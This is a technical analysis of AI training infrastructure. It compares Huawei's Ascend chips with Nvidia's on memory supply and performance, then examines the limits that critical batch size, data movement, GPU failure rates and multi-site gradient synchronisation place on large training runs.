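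The immediate shortage is of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Huawei has relied on foreign HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks before US export controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's own producers are only starting to make HBM in volume. Of the 1.5 million chips, about 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and half of the total use slower memory that suits them to only part of the work of answering users. The rest depend on the stockpile and on smuggling.

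Using more, weaker chips makes this shortage worse because each chip needs its own memory. A B300 has 288 gigabytes. Matching its 8-bit speed takes five 950DTs, which together have 720 gigabytes in the larger version or 480 in the smaller one. Huawei therefore needs more memory, its scarcest part, for each unit of computing power.

Epoch AI calculated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone and split the gap with Nvidia into two factors.

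| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total gap in compute | About 200× | About 100× |

On a logarithmic scale, memory supply accounts for 81 per cent of the gap in 2026 and 52 per cent in 2028. Memory and chip performance therefore contribute about equally by 2028, although Epoch AI describes the change as a shift from memory to chip performance. The 9× figure is uncertain because Nvidia has not settled how much memory its 2028 chip will have. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, and reported configurations range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte.

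Memory supply should improve because Chinese manufacturers are expanding quickly. Epoch AI uses an industry estimate that CXMT, the largest of them, will raise its HBM production capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028.

Export controls make it hard for China to improve its chips' performance because they keep the most advanced manufacturing equipment out of the country. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, can fit only about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC, which makes Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects this gap to last until at least 2030. Huawei plans to double its chips' speed with each of the next two generations, the Ascend 960 and the Ascend 970. The 960 will go on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), and the 970 is planned for late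 2028. Better transistors will contribute only about 20 per cent over that period, so most of the gain has to come from putting more silicon into each package. Nvidia, whose silicon is denser, is also enlarging its packages.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in peak speed per chip to grow from about 7× to 17.5× in 2027. The larger figure compares Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's Ascend 950 and depends heavily on the number format. With 16-bit numbers, Rubin's peak is only 5.3 times that of the older Ascend 910C. A developer using Nvidia chips would therefore lose much of the advantage if it could not make 8-bit or 4-bit training work.

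In late 2025, as part of a case for keeping export controls, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argued that Huawei could not make up for its weaker chips by producing more of them. McGuire estimated that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's total compute. In the most generous scenario, Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025 and 4 million in 2027, when its output would equal 2 per cent of Nvidia's compute. A hundredfold increase on 2025 would be 80 million chips, or 20 times the 2027 figure, and would bring Huawei to roughly 40 per cent.

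These totals cover everything the two companies make, and one training run needs far less. At 30 per cent utilisation, a 950DT would perform about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. A run the size of Grok 4's, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would need about 190,000 of them with perfect goodput and about 300,000 with a goodput of 65 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 320,000 in 2026, including those with smuggled memory. Huawei could supply such a run only if one developer received nearly all of a year's production.

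### Can better systems close the gap?

Huawei's engineers argue for comparing whole systems rather than single chips, because what matters is how much work the system delivers. Even good training runs use less than half of their chips' peak speed, so faster networks, better software and models that suit the hardware could get more work from the same chips.

The best published evidence concerns running models. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix. For each trillion operations per second of the chips' peak speed, the system read 4.45 prompt tokens per second and wrote 1.29 answer tokens. Both figures were higher than published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800. The large group of fast-linked chips helped because the researchers could spread the model over 320 processors, with one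 expert on each. But this is Huawei's own test, it compares results from different set-ups, and it measures how fully the chips were used rather than how fast they were. Training also requires the chips to combine gradients, which running a model does not.

Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will link 8,192 chips. Its advertised link speed works out at about 1 terabyte per second per chip in each direction, slightly more than in Nvidia's Blackwell rack. The two speeds aren't directly comparable, because all 72 GPUs in Nvidia's rack can send to any of the others at full speed at the same time. Huawei's design combines groups of 64 chips into eight groups of 1,024, so distant chips have to share links. Huawei has not published how much data can cross the system when every chip is sending. Epoch AI thinks the design could work well if software keeps most of the traffic local.

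Huawei's CANN software could improve fairly quickly. Nvidia's lead comes partly from years of working with leading AI companies that used its chips intensively and found their faults. Export controls now give Chinese developers a reason to do the same for Huawei. Epoch AI considers this a plausible way for CANN to become competitive, but says it is still years behind.

These gains are limited because utilisation can't exceed 100 per cent. If Nvidia's chips run at 40 per cent, running at 100 per cent would give Huawei only a 2.5-fold advantage in utilisation, while Nvidia's 8-bit peak speed is about 5 times higher. A more realistic rise from 30 to 45 per cent would lower the replacement ratio in the earlier example from 9.2 to 6.2. Better systems can therefore remove much of the penalty on top of the speed gap, but Huawei would still need several times as many chips.

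### Models trained on Chinese chips

Until recently, there were few large training runs on Chinese chips to judge by. More than 90 per cent of the 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 in Blablová and Rahman's data used Western hardware. The first that reportedly used only Chinese chips was iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, in January 2024.

The largest known example is now Meituan's LongCat-2.0. Meituan reported that it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips and more than 35 trillion tokens. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token. Cunningham estimates its training compute with a standard rule of six operations per active parameter per token:

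6 × 48 × 10⁹ × 35 × 10¹² ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

LongCat's training run used about half as much compute as GPT-4's and a fiftieth as much as Grok 4's. Cunningham infers from the chips' limited memory that they were probably Ascend 910Bs or similar chips, in which case the run would have taken about 33 days. Meituan says it never had to roll the run back to an earlier state, which would be impressive on a cluster of that size, but it has not disclosed the run's duration, utilisation or failure rate. LongCat shows that a developer can complete a large pretraining run on weaker chips, but we can't calculate the replacement ratio without those figures.

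China Telecom used a smaller cluster of 8,192 Ascend 910Cs to pretrain its Xing4 model, which uses 17 billion parameters per token, according to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026). Its engineers chose the model's structure partly to suit the hardware. For example, they tested forms of attention that move less data through memory and measured how a shallower network with wider expert layers affected speed on Ascends. The company also trained the newer Xing4.1-Preview on 8,192 Ascend processors, according to Yicai's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026), which cites Huawei. At 30 per cent utilisation, 8,192 910Cs would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, somewhat less than GPT-4's training required.

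It is less clear how much DeepSeek has used Ascends. Cunningham cites reports that it used them for some of its V4 model's training, but finds no proof that it used them for pretraining. The chips can handle the later stages, known as post-training. A team led by Huawei used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to adjust all 1.6 trillion parameters of an existing DeepSeek model, according to the Shenzhen government's account in James (2026), *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*.

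Cunningham also models a larger training run of an estimated 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the size of the one for Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The run would take about 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs (range 33 to 146 days) and about five days on the same number of GB300s. Cunningham concludes that 50,000 to 100,000 Ascends, available for most of a year, could support the whole project, including the experiments before the final run.

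Chinese developers still seem to prefer Nvidia's chips for their most important runs when they can get them, but DeepSeek may be about to change that. It plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

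## How many chips one run can use

A developer can't shorten a training run indefinitely by adding chips, even if every chip is in one building. Training steps run one after another, so extra chips can only share the work within a step, and only up to a point. Chip failures also become more frequent as a run uses more chips.

### Critical batch size

The simplest way to use extra chips is to give each step a larger batch. This helps because the gradient from one batch only estimates the gradient for all the training text, much as a poll estimates an election result. While batches are small, doubling the batch improves the estimate enough to halve the number of steps the model needs. Once the estimate is good, adding more data to each step helps little.

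Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with an equation for the training data a model needs to reach a given loss. Dividing by the batch size gives the number of steps:

tokens = D_min × (1 + B / B_crit)

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit / B)

Here B is the batch size in tokens, D_min is the least data that can reach the loss, and S_min is the fewest steps that can reach it. The critical batch size, B_crit, equals D_min / S_min. A run at this batch size needs twice the minimum data and twice the minimum number of steps.

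| Batch size | Tokens (minimum = 1) | Steps (minimum = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of critical | 1.1 | 11 |
| One fifth of critical | 1.2 | 6 |
| Critical | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times critical | 11 | 1.1 |

Suppose a developer adds chips in proportion to the batch size, so that each step takes the same time. Going from a tenth of the critical batch size to the critical batch size takes ten times the chips, finishes training 5.5 times sooner and uses 1.8 times the total compute. Multiplying the chips by ten again finishes training only 1.8 times sooner and uses 5.5 times the compute. Most of the computation on the chips added in this second expansion is wasted, even though utilisation stays high.

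To measure the critical batch size, Bergsma and colleagues had to find out how much data each batch size needs to reach the same loss. They trained models on several amounts of data at each batch size, fitted a curve of loss against data, and read off the amount for the target loss. In total they trained about 400 models with 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters. Earlier work had tied the critical batch size to the loss, but they found that it depends on the amount of training data and not on the size of the model:

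B_crit ≈ 0.0471 × D_min^0.462, in sequences of 2,048 tokens

The exponent rises to about 0.5 when the fit includes all of their runs, so the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data.

An independent study by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues found an exponent of 0.47 with a different dataset and training method. Bergsma and colleagues also compare their formula with a 2019 experiment on Google's BERT language model, in which doubling the batch from 8.4 million to 16.8 million tokens gave no speed-up. The formula puts BERT's critical batch size between those two sizes, at about 12 million tokens. This is only rough support, because the equation for steps predicts that the doubling would still cut the number of steps by almost 30 per cent.

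### The minimum training time

Since S_min equals D_min / B_crit, the minimum number of steps also grows roughly with the square root of the data. Training on a hundred times as much data allows a batch about ten times as large but still takes about ten times as many steps.

The table applies the fitted formula to large training sets. The last column uses a step time of 10 seconds, chosen only for illustration.

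| Minimum data (tokens) | Critical batch size (tokens) | Minimum steps | Steps at the critical batch size | Time at 10 seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 98 million | 102,000 | 204,000 | 24 days |
| 100 trillion | 283 million | 353,000 | 706,000 | 82 days |
| 1,000 trillion | 821 million | 1.2 million | 2.4 million | 282 days |

An infinitely large batch would halve the times in the last column. However many chips the developer bought, the times could fall further only if each step became faster.

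Current runs are probably some way from this limit. At 10 million tokens per step, the top of the current range, a 10-trillion-token run would waste only about 10 per cent of its data. A developer could use ten times the chips, raise the batch to the critical size and finish in about a fifth of the time.

That estimate depends on a long extrapolation. The largest training set in Bergsma and colleagues' experiments had 0.55 trillion tokens, and even the first row of the table has almost twenty times as many. They also used only one dataset, one optimisation algorithm and one sequence length, and a different optimiser might tolerate larger batches.

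The limit will also get closer as training compute grows. A common rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, so model size and dataset size each grow with the square root of compute. If compute grows by 4.2× a year, data grows by 2.0× and the minimum number of steps by about 1.5×. Training runs have lengthened by close to 1.5× a year since 2018, so longer runs could absorb the extra steps. If runs stop getting longer, each step will have to do 2.8 times as much arithmetic in about a third less time every year.

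To finish sooner, a developer can also train a smaller model on more data. The extra data raises the critical batch size, and the smaller model needs less arithmetic per token. In Bergsma and colleagues' large-batch runs, a model with 266 million parameters and 80 tokens per parameter did better on both time and compute than one with 610 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. This advantage depends on the developer adding chips mainly through data parallelism. If chips could split the work on each token perfectly, a step would take the same time whatever the size of the model, and a larger model trained on less data would finish first.

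### Dividing a step more finely

When the batch can't grow any further, the only way to use more chips is to give each one a smaller piece of every step. The chips then spend more of their time moving data and less doing arithmetic. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) estimates when this would start to matter.

Nearly all the arithmetic in a language model is multiplication of matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes n³ multiplications but moves only about 3n² numbers, so a chip is more likely to wait for data when the matrices are small. On an H100 working with 8-bit numbers, moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic when the matrices have fewer than about 900 rows. If a run has to finish in a fixed time, the number of chips must grow in proportion to the compute. Layer widths and batch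 sizes grow more slowly than that, so each chip's share of the matrices shrinks.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the best combination of data, tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism for a three-month run. They recorded the run size at which utilisation dropped below 80 per cent of what a single GPU can sustain. "Sparse" models here are mixture-of-experts models, and "dense" models use all their parameters for every token.

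| GPU | Dense model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is forty times the size of Grok 4's. Finishing it in three months would take about 6.5 million H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. By this estimate, data movement inside a single site is no obstacle to a run on a few hundred thousand chips.

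The A100 has about a third of the H100's speed, but it supports slightly larger training runs for dense models before utilisation falls, because its network is faster relative to its arithmetic. The V100 has about the same ratio of network speed to arithmetic speed as the H100, and the H100 supports a much larger run than the V100. So a developer with weaker chips can reach the same run size if the links between them are good enough. This supports Huawei's strategy of connecting hundreds or thousands of Ascends into one fast group.

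Beyond the point where utilisation starts to fall, a developer can still speed up a run by adding chips, though each one contributes less. Eventually it runs into a limit set by latency, the delay before an operation or a message can finish however small it is. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for one matrix multiplication on an A100 and allowed the same again for the network. Their model has 100 blocks of layers, and each block needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, all in sequence:

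100 × 4 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds per step

3 months / 3.6 milliseconds ≈ 2.2 billion steps

2.2 billion steps × 4 million tokens ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens

At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest dense model that could be trained on that many tokens has about 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training it takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, at six operations per parameter per token. Under these assumptions, no number of chips would allow a larger run in three months.

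Both limits are very sensitive to the assumptions, because they grow with the square of the batch size and of the run's length. Doubling the batch size doubles the number of tokens processed in the same number of steps. Under the 20-to-1 rule, the model is then also twice as large, so training takes four times the compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say their estimates could be wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

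### What has changed since 2024

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's most important assumption was that batch size could grow with the sixth root of training compute. They used a batch size of about 4 million tokens in their hand calculations. When they tried a faster growth rate that DeepSeek had reported, close to the cube root, the point where utilisation falls moved from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. They called that rather optimistic and asked for better evidence on critical batch sizes.

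A later result from Bergsma and colleagues implies that, if data grows with the square root of compute, the critical batch size grows with roughly the fourth root. This growth rate lies between the two assumptions. For a 10-trillion-token run, a fifth of the critical batch size is about 20 million tokens, and training at that size requires 20 per cent more data than the minimum. This batch size is five times the figure in the 2024 calculation. Because the compute limit depends on the square of the batch size, it would rise about 24-fold, to roughly 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This estimate is rough because it relies on a long extrapolation, but it suggests that the 2024 baseline was too pessimistic.

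The H100 systems in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation had fast links only within groups of eight GPUs. When they simulated H100s with fast links between all GPUs in the cluster, the limit for dense models rose twentyfold, to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Nvidia's newer GB300 rack links 72 GPUs, with up to 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU counting both directions, according to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026). A 72-GPU group probably captures only part of the twentyfold gain. The newer chips are also faster, so they need more data each second to stay as busy as H100s.

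Bandwidth between racks has grown only about as fast as chip speed. Meta's version of the GB200 rack gives each GPU 100 gigabytes per second for traffic to other racks, twice as much as in the simulated H100 system, but each of the rack's Blackwell GPUs does more than twice as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100.

Sparse models have also become normal at the frontier. Meta's Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token, according to NVIDIA (2026). Sparsity lowers the limit because each expert processes only a fraction of the batch, which makes its matrices smaller, but it also raises the limit by giving the chips another way to divide the work. In the simulation, the net effect was a higher limit for the A100 and H100. Nobody knew in 2024 whether sparse models could also use larger batches, or how much data they should get. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph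 assumed 20 tokens for every parameter, including the inactive ones, and the ratio for Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is about 22.

Finally, the simulation left out chip failures. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected failures to be difficult but probably manageable in clusters of a million GPUs or more.

### How often a large run stops

In ordinary synchronous training, every chip waits for the others at every step, so a single failure can stop the whole run. Lockwood, in *Revisiting Reliability in Large Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, describes the standard model of this as a pile of machines connected in series. If each GPU fails independently at the same rate, the time between interruptions is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs:

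time between interruptions = GPU-hours per interruption / number of GPUs

*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), which Meta published in October 2026, reports about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions during the training of the company's frontier Muse Wonder models. At that rate, a single GPU would run for more than five years between interruptions, but a run on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 28 minutes, and a run on a million would be interrupted in less than three.

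The time lost to an interruption depends on how the run recovers. The software regularly saves the model's state as a checkpoint. After a failure, it has to detect the problem, replace the faulty machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat the steps since then. Suppose detection takes one minute and restarting takes six. If the run saves a checkpoint every four minutes, it also loses an average of two minutes of work. Each interruption then loses nine minutes on average.

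| GPUs in the run | Time between interruptions | Goodput if each costs nine minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 2.9 hours | 95% |
| 100,000 | 28 minutes | 68% |
| 300,000 | 9.4 minutes | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8 minutes | None |

Under these assumptions, a run could not use many more than 300,000 GPUs. Useful work, which is the number of GPUs times goodput, would peak at about 157,000 GPUs with a goodput of 50 per cent, and adding chips beyond that would slow the run down.

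More frequent checkpoints would help only a little, since noticing the failure and restarting take seven of the nine minutes. To keep goodput at 85 per cent, a run that stops completely at every interruption could lose no more than about four minutes each time with 100,000 GPUs, or 25 seconds with a million.

### Two years of GPU reliability

Meta's Llama 3 provides a comparison from 2024. Its largest version trained on 16,384 H100s for 54 days, and the run had 419 unexpected failures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*. That is one failure every three hours, or:

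16,384 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours / 419 ≈ 50,700 GPU-hours per failure

So the individual GPU was no more reliable in the Muse Wonder run than in the Llama 3 run, and by these figures slightly less so. Lee and colleagues write that firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the figure above 54,000 GPU-hours. That is about 15 per cent better than at first and 7 per cent better than Llama 3, and it would give a million GPUs about 3.2 minutes between interruptions instead of 2.8. (The two counts may not cover the same events. Llama 3's leaves out planned stops, and an "interruption" can include problems that no component failure caused.)

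Hardware causes most interruptions. GPUs and their memory accounted for half of the failures during Llama 3's training. Meta (2025) attributes more than 66 per cent of interruptions to hardware when it includes other parts such as network switches. Some faults slow a machine without stopping it, and every other machine in the run then has to wait for it at each step.

The failure record looks better per unit of computing. If a Blackwell GPU fails about as often per hour as an H100, a run that needs a given amount of computing has fewer than half as many interruptions on Blackwells, because they are more than twice as fast.

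### How Meta keeps Prometheus running

Prometheus, Meta's cluster in New Albany, Ohio, has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several linked buildings, and Meta plans to expand it to about a million. Lee and colleagues report goodput above 85 per cent for the pretraining of Muse Wonder and above 90 per cent for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning probably has the higher figure because a failure among the chips that generate attempts need not stop the rest.

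Meta keeps spare GPUs in each rack. A GPU elsewhere in the building can't simply take over from a broken one, because tensor and expert parallelism depend on the rack's fast links. Without a spare, one broken GPU can put the other 71 in its rack out of use. If every interruption required a day's repair, about 3.7 per cent of racks would be at least one GPU short at any moment (72 GPUs × 24 hours / 47,000 GPU-hours per interruption). In a cluster of a million GPUs, that is roughly 500 racks.

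Goodput doesn't include the cost of spare chips. Companies may have to buy 10 to 20 per cent more hardware than they need as a buffer against failures, according to Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale*. Google Cloud rents out hardware, so it has a reason to choose a high figure. If a developer bought 15 per cent extra and achieved a goodput of 85 per cent, 74 per cent of the GPU-hours it paid for would go into lasting progress. It could recover some of the difference by running small jobs on the spares until it needed them.

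Meta also isolates a failed copy of the model so that the other copies can carry on, which helps far more than spares do. If a million GPUs hold 100 copies of a model, with 10,000 GPUs for each copy, a GPU still fails somewhere in the cluster every 2.8 minutes, but any one copy fails only every 4.7 hours. If it takes nine minutes to bring that copy back, the run loses about 3 per cent of its capacity, whereas without isolation it would make no progress. While one copy is down, the other 99 train on a batch that is 1 per cent smaller. The returning copy can take its parameters from a healthy one, so the whole run does not have to go back to a checkpoint.

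With isolation, the share of computing time lost to failures depends mainly on the size of one copy and hardly at all on the size of the run. However, the method needs many copies, and each copy needs a worthwhile share of the batch. In the example, a critical batch size of 98 million tokens would leave about a million tokens for each copy. If the critical batch size were much smaller than the formula predicts, the developer would have to use fewer, larger copies, and each failure would put more GPUs out of action. Isolation also helps little when a fault in the power supply, the cooling or a major network switch takes out many copies together.

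Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* argues that failures will not constrain the size of training runs in practice, even for much larger models. It assumes the same failure rate, about one per 50,000 hours for an H100, and examines when saving checkpoints would take more time than training. Meta's experience so far is consistent with that conclusion, since goodput above 85 per cent means a modest loss. But the conclusion depends on the software. If every GPU stopped for nine minutes at each failure, a million-GPU run would make no progress, and hardware reliability is not improving fast enough to change that. Meta would need 470,000 GPU-hours per interruption, almost nine times its current figure, for a million GPUs to run for 28 minutes between interruptions, as 100,000 did in the Muse Wonder run.

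A developer with weaker chips reaches this point sooner. Cunningham estimates that replacing one GB300 in frontier training takes 8 to 10 of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs, so matching a run on 100,000 GB300s would take 800,000 to a million Ascends. Even if an Ascend failed no more often than Meta's GPUs did, that run would be interrupted about every three minutes, compared with every 28 minutes for the Nvidia run. The developer would need isolation, spares and fast restarts that work with up to a million chips.

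## What it takes to run one training job across distant sites

The limits on batch size and reliability apply even when every chip is in one building. Splitting a run between distant sites adds another limit, because the sites have to combine their gradients after every batch, over links far longer than any inside a data centre. The slowdown depends on how long this exchange takes compared with how long the chips take to process a batch.

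### The synchronisation condition

Suppose the sites share the work only through data parallelism, so that each holds at least one complete copy of the model. In the worst case, their chips sit idle until the sites have combined their gradients. To keep the idle time small, a developer needs

distance / signal speed + gradient size / bandwidth ≤ r × time per batch

where r is the slowdown it will accept, such as 5 per cent.

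The first term is latency, the delay before the first bit arrives. Even hollow-core fibre, in which light travels through air, cuts the usual 5 microseconds per kilometre by only a third. The second term is the time the rest of the data takes to follow. The time per batch comes from the training plan:

time per batch = training time × batch size / training tokens

A larger batch means fewer steps, so the sites exchange gradients less often and have longer to do it.

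How much data the sites send, and how far, depends on how they combine their gradients. If 23 sites used one of their number as a hub, it would have to receive 22 full gradients. A ring avoids this by linking the sites in a closed loop, where each communicates only with its two neighbours. The software cuts the gradient into 23 pieces and assigns each piece to a different collecting site. For each piece, the two sites farthest from the collecting site send their numbers towards it, one in each direction. Every site along the way adds its own numbers and passes on the sum. The collecting site adds the two sums and sends the total back both ways.

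The data travels halfway round the loop and back, so the distance in the formula is the length of the whole loop. All 23 pieces move at the same time, and each link carries 22/23 of a gradient in each direction. That amount hardly changes if the developer adds more sites.

In practice, the chips can keep calculating during most of the exchange. The backward pass runs from the last layer to the first, so the last layer's gradient is ready to send while the chips still have all the earlier layers to process, and the rest of the pass doesn't need the combined gradient. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, therefore takes the longer of the calculation and communication times instead of adding them. Li and colleagues point out that only the first layer's exchange has no calculation left to overlap with.

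### A 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* applies this condition to a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run. The 2025 design puts data centres near 23 existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and connects them with a 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre.

Ten gigawatts would power about 51,000 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, or 3.7 million GPUs. At 30 per cent utilisation, they would perform about 4.8 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days, roughly 100 times Grok 4's training compute. Epoch AI imagines using all of it to pretrain a sparse model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens:

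6 × 4 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹⁵ = 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Epoch AI chose pure pretraining as a stress test. A real developer would probably use much of this compute for reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which are easier to spread across sites.

For the batch size, Epoch AI extrapolates Bergsma and colleagues' formula for the critical batch size and gets 1.1 billion tokens. The run then takes about 1.8 million steps, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each. The gradient has 72 trillion numbers of 16 bits each, or 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 10¹⁵ bits). With links of 6 petabits per second, the exchange takes:

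latency: 4,800 km × 5 microseconds + 23 switches × 28 microseconds ≈ 25 ms

transfer: 1.15 petabits / 6 petabits per second ≈ 192 ms

total: about 217 ms, which Epoch AI rounds to 220

That is 4.6 per cent of the time per batch. With no overlap, the exchanges would add four to five days to the 100-day run.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but the racks have enough network ports to supply it. Each rack has 72 ports of 400 gigabits per second, so even the smallest site, with about 1,530 racks, could send 44 petabits per second. Its two links would carry a combined 12 petabits per second, an oversubscription of about 1:4. Meta already trains across buildings with ratios of 1:3 to 1:8, though over much shorter distances.

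### What the network would cost

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Laying cable underground | 4,800 km at $53,000 per km | $256 million |
| Fibre | 118 pairs at $57 per km each | $32 million |
| Switches | 236 per site at $21,600 | $117 million |

Epoch AI puts the total cost of the network at about $410 million. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks about $150 billion, so the network would add less than 0.2 per cent to their combined cost.

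Most of the cost of laying the cable is digging the trench, so extra capacity is cheap. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) says that laying 1,000 fibre pairs between two cities costs only slightly more than laying 200.

However, Epoch AI's list leaves out transceivers, the devices that convert signals between electricity and light. If each transceiver carries 800 gigabits per second, a link of 6 petabits per second needs 7,500 at each end, and 23 links need 345,000 in total. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, reported in 2024 that 800-gigabit transceivers with a range of more than 2 kilometres cost at least ten times as much as short-range ones. If each costs $10,000, they add about $3.5 billion, more than eight times Epoch AI's figure for the whole network.

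Epoch AI also excludes amplifiers, which it thinks would cost less than $5 million, but that looks too low. Patel and colleagues say a long route needs amplifiers every 60 to 100 kilometres, so this one would have about 60 amplifier sites, each serving 118 fibre pairs. That works out to less than $700 per pair at each site. Even if amplifiers cost 100 times Epoch AI's estimate, the network would cost about $4.3 billion, still less than 2 per cent of the cost of the buildings and chips.

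### What would break the design

The table changes one part of the design at a time. The last column also shows the slowdown if the exchange doesn't overlap with any calculation.

| Change | Time per batch | Time per exchange | Exchange relative to batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 s | 0.22 s | 5% |
| 2.5 times the power and sites, 12,000 km ring | 4.8 s | 0.25 s | 5% |
| 1 petabit per second | 4.8 s | 1.2 s | 25% |
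| 0.6 petabits per second | 4.8 s | 1.9 s | 41% |
| Ten times the parameters, same number active | 4.8 s | 1.9 s | 41% |
| Batch of 220 million tokens | 0.95 s | 0.22 s | 23% |
| Batch of 63 million tokens | 0.27 s | 0.22 s | 80% |
| Internet link of 10 gigabits per second | 4.8 s | 32 hours | 24,000 times |

The second row covers a developer with weaker chips. At 16 bits, Huawei's CloudMatrix needs about 2.5 times as much power per FLOP/s as Nvidia's rack, so a developer with similar chips would need 25 gigawatts. The row is therefore based on 58 sites and a proportionally longer ring. The extra distance adds less than 40 milliseconds. If the weaker chips reached the same utilisation, spreading them over more sites would barely slow the run.

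Bandwidth matters much more. Patel and colleagues considered 5 petabits per second a reasonable near-term assumption between sites in the same region, but only 1 petabit per second between regions. Even with a tenth of the bandwidth in Epoch AI's design, most of the gradient exchange could happen during the backward pass, because that pass takes about two thirds of the time per batch, or 3.2 seconds. That works only if each site processes its share of the batch in one go. If a site splits its share into several portions, as pipeline parallelism requires, the gradients aren't final until the last portion, which leaves much less time to exchange them during the backward pass.

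A larger model isn't necessarily a problem, since it also takes longer to process each batch. Dividing the transfer time by the time per batch gives:

transfer time / time per batch = (16 × sparsity × useful FLOP/s) / (6 × batch size × bandwidth)

Here sparsity is total parameters divided by active parameters, which is 18 in Epoch AI's design, and useful FLOP/s is the speed of the whole cluster after accounting for utilisation. Model size cancels out. If a developer makes the model ten times larger at the same sparsity and keeps the same chips, the ratio stays at 4 per cent, though the run takes ten times as long. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs ten times the computing power, which raises the ratio to 40 per cent.

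Adding experts without activating more of them also raises the ratio. In an experiment by Li and colleagues with 128 experts and 1:16 oversubscription, training was 49 per cent faster when the long links carried pipeline-parallel traffic than when they carried data-parallel traffic.

The batch size is the weakest input. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens, and at that size the exchange would take almost as long as the calculation. Below about 115 million tokens, latency alone uses up the 5 per cent allowance, so more bandwidth could not bring the exchange within it. V3 had far less training data than Epoch AI's imagined 10-gigawatt run, so the formula predicts a larger batch for that run. But the run would use about 3,600 times as much data as the largest training set in Bergsma and colleagues' experiments.

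The large batch also wastes data. A run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum data, but Epoch AI put all 2,000 trillion tokens into Bergsma and colleagues' formula as if they were the minimum. By the same equations, its run would reach only the loss that very small batches could achieve with about 800 trillion tokens. Batches of 220 million tokens would raise that figure to about 1,650 trillion. Twice as much useful data would be well worth a 23 per cent slowdown, if the chips inside each site could still work efficiently on such small shares of each batch.

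An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for this method. At 10 gigabits per second, the exchanges alone would take more than 6,000 years. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, about a hundredth of the size, would take 5,000 years over home connections with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

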